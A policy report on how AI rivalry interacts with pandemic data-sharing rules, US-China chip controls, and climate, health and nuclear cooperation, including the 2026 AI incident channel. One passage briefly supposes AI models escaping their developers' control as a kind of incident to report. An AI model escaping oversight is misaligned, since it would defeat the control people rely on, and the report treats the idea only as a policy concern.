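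Love would close this gap by having each country require a contract with the WHO from any manufacturer that registers or sells a pandemic product there. The rule would apply whatever data the manufacturer had used, so scientists could share sequences freely. The weakness is that a government might have to refuse a vaccine while its own people were dying. Manufacturers would take the threat of refusal more seriously if they had to sign before an emergency and many large markets adopted the rule. Love acknowledges that governments could ignore the rule, and that some oppose it because they don't want to enforce it or doubt that others will.

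AI may make it easier to use genetic data to cause harm. In February 2026, Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* reported that scientists had cited this danger when they urged the WHO to verify database users' identities and record what they accessed.

This gives countries that want registration as a way to secure benefits a second argument for it. But the two purposes call for different controls. To collect payments, database operators need to know which institutions are using their data. To prevent misuse, they may need to check individuals and withhold some data even from those who have signed a contract. Such limits could slow work on vaccines, and they would do little about sequences that are already public. The March draft requires users to follow biosafety and biosecurity laws, but it does not require databases to verify users'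 identities.

Negotiators could address AI more directly in future. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity are negotiating over genetic data from all kinds of organisms, and a paper for the convention has a section on AI.

AI could also make a compromise easier. Developers can train a model by sending it to each country's computers in turn, which would let scientists learn from restricted sequences without copying them out of the country that holds them. But the trained model would contain much of the data's value, so a country that let the model leave would need a contract covering it as well as the sequences.

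### The American route around the agreement

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His order cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments, and AI played no part in it. The United States has not joined the Pandemic Agreement, although it is home to many of the companies whose vaccines and AI models would make the exchange valuable.

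The United States has instead offered countries health aid in return for pathogen samples and data. It had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health deals by late April 2026, according to Health Policy Watch. In the same article, Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute warns that such deals can weaken a multilateral system by letting countries bypass its obligations. The deals can appeal to a poor country because it can use the aid this year, while the main PABS benefit would arrive only in a pandemic.

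A country that signs a side deal may still share the same samples through the WHO, but the WHO can demand less from companies in return, because those that can get a virus through Washington have less reason to sign a benefit contract. Pakistan argued in November, by contrast, that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access. That argument is more persuasive for a company that wants a steady supply of data from many countries than for one that needs a single virus.

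The database rules also affect what American AI companies would owe. Under the European Union's open option, a company could train a model on the sequences and sell access to it without owing any benefits. If every database required a contract, the company would have to accept the terms even though the United States had stayed out of the agreement, or rely on data the US government had obtained through its own deals.

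## Diplomatic record: US-China technology rivalry and cooperation on shared risks

The United States and China together emit more than 40 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and have two of the three largest nuclear arsenals. Since 2021, they have broken off or narrowed several of the channels through which they worked on shared risks. The United States also repeatedly restricted China's access to the chips used to train AI models during this period, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

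### What would count as spillover

Spillover is the spread of conflict or cooperation from one issue to another. The dispute over AI would spill over if, for example, China stopped climate talks because of chip controls, or the United States dropped a joint flu project for fear of losing AI secrets.

Timing is the easiest thing to check, since a restriction can't have caused a break in cooperation that came before it. Stated reasons also help, because a government that wants a grievance remedied usually names it, though it may omit other motives. If AI rivalry is the cause, projects that use restricted chips or data should suffer most. If talks on a risk continue just after a new restriction, the restriction alone was not enough to stop them.

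| Date | Technology rivalry | Climate, health and nuclear channels |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The US restricts exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations | Nine days later, the two climate envoys issue a joint statement |
| July 2021 | – | China rejects a second WHO study of COVID-19's origins |
| September to November 2021 | China's Data Security Law takes effect | The two countries issue the Glasgow Declaration on climate |
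| August 2022 | – | China suspends climate talks |
| October 2022 | The US introduces its first broad controls on AI chips | Five weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to resume climate talks |
| October 2023 | The US tightens the controls | In November officials discuss nuclear arms and issue the Sunnylands climate statement |
| July 2024 | – | China suspends the nuclear talks |
| December 2024 | The US restricts memory chips used for AI | Eleven days later, the two countries renew a narrower science agreement |
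| January to April 2025 | – | President Trump orders withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the WHO; the US limits Chinese access to health and genomic data |
| September to December 2025 | The US extends export limits to affiliates of listed companies, suspends the rule in a trade truce, then agrees to sales of a stronger Nvidia chip | The US stays away from the COP30 climate summit |
| January 2026 | – | The US withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris Agreement take effect |
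| September 2026 | The two countries agree on a channel for AI incidents | They agree to speed up work on military crisis communications |
| November 2026 | The US restricts China's remote use of AI chips | On the day the rule takes effect, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announce a nuclear dialogue; the US misses COP31 |
| December 2026 | The trade truce, which runs to 10 January, awaits another Trump-Xi meeting | The US and China still have no talks on nuclear limits |

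Four of these restrictions were each followed by new cooperation within six weeks, and a fifth took effect on the same day. Chip controls clearly did not make cooperation impossible. The timing doesn't show that the restrictions helped, though, because summits follow a calendar and officials may like to publish an awkward rule before the leaders meet.

China usually answered technology controls with trade measures. In July 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after the memory chip rule. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, ten days after the American rule on affiliates. Washington then suspended the affiliates rule for a year as part of the trade truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged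 the suspension to 10 January 2027. China's trade measures can affect climate policy, because wind turbines and electric motors use rare earths. China did not walk out of climate or nuclear talks in response to the technology controls, though it did so over Taiwan.

### Climate: Taiwan, then American elections

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China, which claims the island, responded on 5 August with eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on migration, crime, drugs and climate change (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). China gave the visit as the reason in its announcement and did not mention technology there. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, replied that suspending climate cooperation punished the whole world, especially developing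 countries.

The first broad controls on AI chips came two months later, so they can't have caused this break. Congress had passed large subsidies for American chip factories the week before the visit, which might have added to the bad feeling. But China returned to the climate talks that November, after a much harsher measure against its chip industry, so it probably didn't leave them over a technology grievance.

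A year later the envoys met at the Sunnylands estate in California and agreed on the Sunnylands statement. Both countries said that their next climate pledges would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane, and they set up a working group. The group met in Washington in May 2024 to discuss the energy transition, methane, deforestation and cooperation between cities, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. China's pledge for 2035 did cover all greenhouse gases, although the American government that negotiated the statement had left office by then. China might have included them without the agreement.

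The larger break came in January 2025, when Trump returned to office and ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement. He dismissed climate change as a "green scam", according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Global Fallout From America's Climate Retreat* (2026). He also complained that the agreement would hurt American industry while China polluted "with impunity", so economic rivalry with China was part of his case, although AI was not. China's foreign ministry expressed concern and said no country could stand apart from climate change.

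Comparing presidents helps separate the effects of technology rivalry from those of domestic politics. According to the Wilson Center's *What's Next for US-China Climate Relations*, the two countries reached a climate deal in 2014 that prepared the way for the Paris Agreement, stopped cooperating during Trump's first term, and started again under Biden. Biden also restricted AI chips more than any president before him. Trump loosened some of those limits in 2025, but official climate cooperation still disappeared. If chip controls had been the main obstacle, cooperation should have done better under Trump than under Biden.

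In February 2025, the Trump administration stopped federal scientists from attending a meeting of the UN's climate science panel in Hangzhou, China. One of them, Katherine Calvin, was co-chairing a working group for the panel's next assessment, and the government also halted the unit that supported the group, according to Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*. The decision was part of a withdrawal from climate diplomacy everywhere, not a quarrel with China. American officials also skipped a board meeting of the Green Climate Fund that month. Later in 2025, the administration fired the State Department's last climate negotiators, Nilsen and Paddison reported in *The US is sitting out the most consequential climate summit*.

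AI rivalry also does not explain why COP31 ended without its main political decision. *国际观察丨COP31落下帷幕 气候多边主义承压前行* (Zhang, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes a split between oil producers and the European Union over fossil fuels and a failure to agree on new global targets. The US government was officially absent, but *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that visiting American lawmakers and governors promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement. Their confidence came from the Democrats' victories in the November elections.

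US-China rivalry in general has probably done some gradual damage to climate cooperation. The World Resources Institute's *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions* argues that years of friction with Washington made China more cautious and transactional, and that Trump's tariff war drew attention away from the climate pledges due in 2025. But AI rivalry explains little of the damage so far. The break in 2022 was over Taiwan, and the much longer one that began in 2025 was caused by American domestic politics.

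### Nuclear weapons: a stated reason and several unstated ones

American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington on 6 November 2023, the first in five years and less than three weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls. On 17 July 2024 China said it would hold off on a second round. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan and other actions that he said had damaged China's "core interests" and mutual trust (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). The State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race.

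At the same press conference, a reporter asked Lin about American pressure on other countries to restrict chip sales to China. He condemned the pressure at length but did not connect it to the nuclear talks. If Beijing had wanted to signal that the talks depended on easing chip controls, Lin could easily have said so then.

The timing fits the Taiwan explanation, though not perfectly. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages, worth about $1 billion in total, that Washington approved after the November meeting. The last, $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, came 29 days before China's announcement. But the United States has sold arms to Taiwan for decades, and China came to the November 2023 talks even though Washington had, for the first time, offered military financing for an arms transfer to the island that August. Something else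 may have changed between the talks and the announcement.

Kulacki argues in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) that Lin's words about mutual trust referred to much more than Taiwan, including tariffs, American military activity near China and restrictions on technology. Analysts quoted in the state-owned Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) also linked the decision to American efforts to contain China's development. This is plausible, but it has the same difficulty as the Taiwan explanation, because chip controls were already in force when China agreed to the first round of talks.

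Disappointment with that round was new in 2024. Kulacki writes that a senior American official complained of learning nothing new about China's forces, while the Chinese side saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". In March 2024 experts from the two countries met unofficially in Shanghai, and one Chinese participant said afterwards that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Kulacki thinks the experts' reports to senior officials probably influenced the suspension.

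China's nuclear build-up is another possible explanation for its suspension of the talks. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. A government expanding its arsenal this quickly has little reason to discuss limits or reveal its plans, and may welcome a grievance that gives it an excuse to stop talking. This would also explain why the talks disappointed the Americans. AI could still have an indirect role if China is building more missiles partly because it fears that AI will help the United States find them, but China has not given that as its reason for suspending the talks.

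In October 2026 China's embassy in Washington repeated that arms control talks were possible if the United States respected China's key interests. A month later, in Shenzhen, Xi agreed to the dialogue. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Xi used the meeting to press Trump on Taiwan, and China's official account of the meeting left out chip controls.

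Technology policy may have added to the mistrust, but the 2024 break in nuclear talks can't be tied to AI in particular. The stated reason was Taiwan, and the build-up and the failed first round probably made the talks easier to abandon.

### The science agreement and joint research

Technology rivalry directly affected the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which since 1979 has provided a framework for joint work on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists among the agreement's benefits flu surveillance that has improved the seasonal vaccine and a study that has helped to prevent millions of birth defects.

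The last full term of the US-China science and technology agreement ended in August 2023. The South China Morning Post reported that two six-month extensions kept it in force until August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the governments renewed it for five years, but only for basic research. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* attributes the changes to a growing rivalry for technological dominance, and the State Department said it wanted to protect national security.

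The US-China science and technology agreement now covers only work between governments, whereas China had understood the old one to encourage universities to cooperate too. Washington also obtained an annex on sharing data and promises about the safety of visiting researchers. Some Republicans opposed even this version. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, accused Biden of constraining the next administration.

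The exclusion matters for shared risks because researchers increasingly use AI to study them. Suppose American and Chinese government scientists want to build a flood forecasting model together. Collecting river measurements is basic research, but developing a new neural network to interpret them might count as work on an emerging technology. An official who isn't sure whether it does may refuse the whole project.

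Joint research was shrinking well before the agreement changed. China overtook Britain in 2015 as the main source of co-authors for American scientists, but CSIS reports that joint publications have fallen since 2018. In other counts the peak came a year or two later, still before the AI chip controls of 2022. The decline followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that started in November 2018 and investigated many scientists of Chinese origin. Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing, which suggests that the cause was specific to relations with the United States, rather than the pandemic or a general decline in Chinese collaboration abroad. CSIS cites research that found losses across many fields, including some unrelated to national security.

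The pandemic had a larger effect on students. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education, and about half of that fall came in the first year. The number of American students in China fell from about 11,600 in 2018–19 to fewer than 500 in 2022–23, because China had closed its borders. But technology policy also played a part. Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to graduate students with ties to Chinese institutions that it believes support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, partly on the ground that some were studying critical fields.

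### How chip and data controls reach other sciences

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. Halving the width of the cells from 50 to 25 kilometres requires four times as many cells in each layer and time steps half as long, so the model needs about eight times as much computing. A laboratory that can't buy a faster computer has to use larger cells or run shorter or fewer simulations. Its model may then be unable to represent the storms that matter most to a city or river basin.

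The United States has restricted Chinese centres that do such work. In April 2021 it restricted seven organisations, including the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, where scientists had won an international prize in 2016 for simulating the atmosphere. The Commerce Department said the organisations were helping China's military build supercomputers. In 2015 the department had refused to let Intel supply chips for another Chinese supercomputer, citing nuclear weapons research. The refusal delayed the machine's upgrade until Chinese engineers had designed a replacement chip.

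These cases show that a control aimed at weapons can affect a computer also used for climate science, though they don't show that climate research suffered much, because the Wuxi computer already ran on Chinese processors. Secrecy has been a more visible effect. Chinese centres have largely stopped entering their newest machines in the public ranking of supercomputers, so foreign scientists know less about what their Chinese colleagues can do.

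AI weather models are less exposed to chip controls than language models because they need far less computing. Huawei, which had been under American export restrictions since 2019, published its Pangu-Weather model in 2023 after training it on 192 Nvidia chips a generation older than those in the 2022 controls. The European weather centre has run the model alongside its own forecasts. The American rule of November 2026 could have a wider effect. It requires a licence for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and it adds licence requirements for advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop buyers from using foreign data centres to get around existing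 limits. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad could lose access whether they are training language models or models for weather or drug design.

Limits on data are a more serious obstacle than limits on chips, because engineers can design a substitute chip but can't replace another country's patient or weather records. In October 2023 China's Ministry of State Security said it had inspected more than 3,000 weather stations with foreign links and found hundreds illegally sending data abroad, which it called a threat to national security. CSIS finds that working with data in China has become harder in general since the 2021 Data Security Law.

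Both governments also restrict foreign access to human genetic data. China's 2019 rules bar foreign organisations from collecting such material in China themselves and require permission for joint studies. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health stopped giving institutions in China access to its protected databases of health and genetic information. A Justice Department rule that took effect that month restricts transfers to China of genomic data on more than 100 Americans. The presidential order behind the rule warned that rival countries could use such data to develop AI. This is unusually direct evidence of spillover, because the US government itself gave AI as one of its reasons for restricting health data.

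Suppose scientists want to know why a new flu kills some healthy young adults, and suspect a genetic variant found in one person in 1,000. A study of 5,000 Americans would include about five carriers. Adding 15,000 Chinese participants would bring the total to about 20, enough to give a much clearer answer. If the two teams can't share individual genomes, they can exchange summary statistics, but may miss effects that appear only when they analyse the records together.

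The American rule has exceptions for federally funded research and many clinical trials, and it does not cover viral genomes, so it does little to stop the sharing that matters most at the start of an outbreak. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health also barred its grant holders from passing money to any foreign partner. That restriction was unrelated to AI or to China in particular, and it could end a joint flu study with a laboratory in London as well as one in Beijing.

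US-China cooperation on health had also weakened for older reasons. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 over the previous three years. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of COVID-19's origins because it included the possibility of a laboratory leak. A senior Chinese health official called the plan disrespectful to common sense, and the White House called China's refusal irresponsible and dangerous. In his order to leave the WHO, Trump also complained that China paid the organization much less than the United States did.

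AI rivalry has thus affected pandemic research more directly than climate or nuclear talks. But the dispute over COVID-19 and the American departure from the WHO have probably harmed cooperation on pandemics more than AI rivalry has, because they damaged the channels the two countries would use to share news of an outbreak.

### Where rivalry has helped

Competition can also reduce a shared danger. China exported 2.6 million electric vehicles to 150 countries and territories in 2025, worth a record $69.6 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), and its exports of solar equipment also set records. Biden defended his clean-energy subsidies as a way to compete with China, and no treaty required either the subsidies or the exports. If each exported car prevented two tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, one year's exports would prevent about 5 million tonnes a year,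 roughly a thousandth of American emissions, and each further year of exports would increase the reduction.

Little of this growth comes from competition over AI, since China was subsidising electric cars and solar panels long before the chip controls. Rivalry has also kept some of the benefit from American buyers, who have faced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars since 2024. AI has a clearer role in China's weather diplomacy. At COP31 China presented Mazu, an AI warning system for dangerous weather that it offers to developing countries. The UN's climate chief praised it as a model of cooperation among such countries. Supplying these systems gives China influence and may give the recipients earlier warnings of floods.

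America's absence from climate diplomacy has given others a reason to negotiate with China too. *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (Mathiesen and Weise, 2025) describes European efforts to replace the United States as China's main climate partner. The EU and China issued a joint climate statement in July 2025, but it contained no new emissions targets.

Fear of a clash can also lead rivals to talk, as it did when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI incident channel and a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That November, former American officials met Chinese experts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, according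 to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Such confidence-building measures require much less of either side than a treaty would. They did not require China to reveal how many missiles it plans to build, or the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan or lift its chip controls.

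## Diplomatic record: whether AI talks displace or support work on other risks

When Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI incident channel in September 2026, they were holding no talks on climate change or nuclear limits. AI diplomacy may take leaders' time, staff, money and public concern away from these older dangers. It may also create contacts, precedents and trades that governments can use to address them.

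### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence of displacement would come from a forum that added AI to its agenda but kept the same format. If the time or money for climate, health or nuclear weapons then fell, and no change of government explained it, AI would be a likely cause. Amounts matter more than shares, because a topic's share can fall when nothing has been cut. If a 10,000-word communiqué has 1,500 words on climate, and the next year's is identical except for 1,000 added words on AI, climate's share falls from 15 to about 13.6 percent even though it still gets 1,500 words.

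The best evidence that AI talks support work on other risks would be that negotiators on another risk used something from them, such as a promise, a working contact or a concession on AI exchanged for one on missiles. Announcements on AI and another risk on the same day are weak evidence, because summits combine unrelated issues.

### A nuclear promise that came through AI

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the strongest example of AI talks supporting work on other risks, mainly because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier but was still willing to make a nuclear promise as part of a discussion of AI. The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva that May, which may have helped lead to the agreement.

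The promise probably required little of either side. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. If neither country planned to build one, the promise barely changed what they did, which makes it shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. It also leaves open how far a human decision can depend on software. Suppose software reads the radar data, puts the chance of an attack at 95 percent and recommends targets, and a president has six minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, but would base it almost entirely on the software's output.

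Later statements cover more than nuclear weapons, but they are vaguer.

| Date | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning and in advice to leaders |
| September 2026 | AI must stay under human control (Chinese account) | Which systems it covers, and what counts as control |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (American account) | Whether it covers every decision or only major operations |

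Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave two versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions and operations. A warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break a rule requiring human involvement in every military decision, but perhaps not one limited to major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

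### The September agreement and the November dialogue

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks came earlier, so this was the first only in the trade format. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments agreed during the state visit to hold the next round in November.

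It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, Abiri (2026) still described the next round as set for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin. No report of a separate meeting had appeared by early December. The governments may have counted conversations around the summit as the round, or officials may have met without announcing it.

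The incident channel was also unfinished. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

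*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three aims for the November round. They were to agree on a definition of a major AI risk, to set rules on what to report, how quickly, and what to do if a side fails to report, and to give China a full part in discussions of AI while letting more countries be heard. None concerned climate, disease or nuclear forces directly, but whether the reporting channel helps with them could depend on the definition. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, a channel for all serious AI incidents would cover it, but one limited to models that escape their developers' control might not.

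Because the dialogue grew out of trade talks, the Treasury and China's economic officials have led much of it. Few of these officials would otherwise negotiate about methane or warheads, so the dialogue probably takes little staff time from those subjects. For the same reason, it does little to introduce arms control experts to one another. The planned memorandum on military crises would do more to connect military officers. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told ABC News that such working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

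### Confidence-building instead of arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) proposes judging the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their forces. She argues that they are not arms control, since they do not restrain either country's AI or alter the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. As a confidence-building measure, the channel would succeed if it prevented one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, even if both kept racing to build better AI.

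Lonergan thinks the United States and China both want the military advantages of AI but fear its effects on nuclear stability. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation. It also sees AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule, which could make it harder for the two countries to agree on what counts as an incident. For example, if a model spread banned political material, Beijing might treat that as a security incident, but Washington almost certainly would not.

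A modest diplomatic channel can later serve a larger purpose, as one set up during the Cold War did. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began by exchanging notices of missile launches. The centres later carried the notifications that arms treaties required, including those under New START. They gave negotiators a working system to build on, though they did not bring about the treaties.

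A communication channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open in a crisis than one between ministers, though the staff would need permission to share bad news quickly.

### Using the momentum of AI diplomacy

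Perry World House proposes that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on the effort to manage emerging technologies. It thinks governments may find more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on many other issues in either field, and it has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. The approach may appeal to China partly because of status, since China is one of the two leading powers in talks on AI, while in nuclear talks states with far larger arsenals ask it to accept limits.

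Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It argues that armed forces can absorb AI only slowly, so an agreement made now could remain relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for a missile-warning system, which takes years to approve, than for software that summarises intelligence, where a ministry might replace the model in an afternoon. The involvement of private companies is another obstacle, but it also helps because commercial developers publish some of their standards and tests, which governments can refer to in an agreement without exposing classified programmes.

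For example, the two governments could agree on a procedure for testing AI in early warning. Each would run its own software on 1,000 simulated alerts, 990 harmless and 10 real, and confirm that officers had reviewed every error. They would share the procedure but keep the software and results secret. This would build on the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. Neither side could check that the other had done the tests, so the agreement would add some confidence but not verification.

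The evidence that AI diplomacy has this kind of momentum is still thin. The 2024 statement fits the argument well. The nuclear dialogue announced in Shenzhen fits it less well, because it includes Russia, which is not part of the US-China AI dialogue, and because Trump had been calling for denuclearisation for other reasons. Perry World House also accepts that the usual difficulties remain, including commitment problems and domestic opposition. Discussing nuclear weapons as part of AI talks may make it easier to start a conversation, but it does not stop a government from wanting more missiles.

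### Agendas, budgets and staff

AI could most plausibly compete with other subjects for leaders' time. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met for about an hour. Ten minutes on AI would take up about a sixth of a meeting that long. In his opening remarks, Trump brought up trade, farm purchases, Iran's nuclear programme and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

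But at their November 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI and also endorsed the new climate working group. ABC News's list of results from the September 2026 summit included the AI channel and a Chinese commitment to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, but nothing on climate or pandemics. AI was on both agendas, so its presence can't explain why climate was on only one, and the change of US president explains it much better.

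Simple counts can also mislead when applied to communiqués of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In 2023 its leaders launched a process on AI governance and still wrote at length about climate. In 2025, after Trump had returned to office, they issued a statement on AI and a charter on wildfires that did not mention climate change. A researcher who counted words might conclude that AI had displaced climate, but the drafters probably left climate out to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

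UN health and climate budgets have moved in different directions. In May 2025 the WHO's members approved $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent less than the organisation had first proposed, largely because of the American withdrawal and cuts in aid. A month later governments agreed to raise the UN climate secretariat's core budget by 10 percent. If AI were taking money from UN work in general, the climate secretariat should have lost funding too. AI does not explain the loss of American climate negotiators either, since the Trump administration dismissed them because it rejected climate diplomacy.

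The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear risk looks more like displacement, but the foundation decided on it before the boom in AI funding. Long one of the largest private funders in the field, it announced in 2021 that it would leave, after evaluators doubted that its nuclear programme could reach its main goal. In 2025 it joined other foundations in a $500 million programme on AI. AI might still help to explain why funding for nuclear work has not recovered.

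These examples can't measure the total effect. Measuring it would require figures for AI and the other risks from the same institutions, covering the same years and using the same definitions. Such figures do not seem to exist for summit time, diplomatic staff, UN spending or grants. Displacement could therefore be happening on a small scale, especially in small foreign ministries where one diplomat covers AI, health and climate.

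### Whether people have a limited supply of worry

Public concern might also be limited. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI already causes. In three online experiments, published in 2025, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits.

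The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants still worried more about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between concerns about different AI risks. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change, pandemics or nuclear war, and reading a few headlines once is different from years of news coverage.

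The COVID-19 pandemic provided a closer test of whether risks compete with each other. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people's attention to climate change fell as their attention to the pandemic rose, but they did not become less worried about climate change. If AI has a similar effect, voters would still tell pollsters that they care about climate change, but journalists and ministers would bring it up less often, which could slow negotiations even if poll results stayed the same.

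Campaigners can also combine the risks. A widely signed statement in 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican dealt with AI and nuclear war together, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by its head, Thomas Greminger. Such a meeting may draw the attention of people who came to hear about AI to nuclear weapons as well.

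### The UN bodies and the Paris Call

Broader AI initiatives could help negotiators on other risks by supplying agreed facts, contacts or warnings.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it provides | Possible use for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Regular assessments | Agreed facts on AI's energy use or biological dangers |
| UN dialogue on AI governance | Governments, with companies and researchers | Regular discussion | Contacts, including for small states |
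| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | Early warning if AI helps to create a pathogen |
| UN call for a global framework (November 2026) | All countries, if they agree | So far only a proposal | A possible model of independent oversight |

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and limited both to non-military uses of AI, so they can help little with nuclear command, where most of the progress has come from the US-China statements. The panel could help more with health. If it published a trusted estimate of how much AI helps someone make a pathogen, the countries negotiating over genetic data would have better grounds for deciding which sequences to restrict.

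The Paris Call has the advantage of including companies, which would often be the first to know about an incident. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. An alert about a dangerous biological model would help the WHO only if someone passed it on.

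Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global AI framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A framework without the United States would leave out many leading AI developers, much as the Pandemic Agreement leaves out many leading drug makers.

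Climate, health and nuclear negotiators show no sign yet of having adopted anything from these four initiatives. Most of the borrowing has been from those fields into work on AI. GCSP cites agreements on ozone, disease, climate and nuclear weapons as reasons to think that rivals can cooperate on AI, and Lonergan draws lessons for the new channel from Cold War hotlines and notifications.
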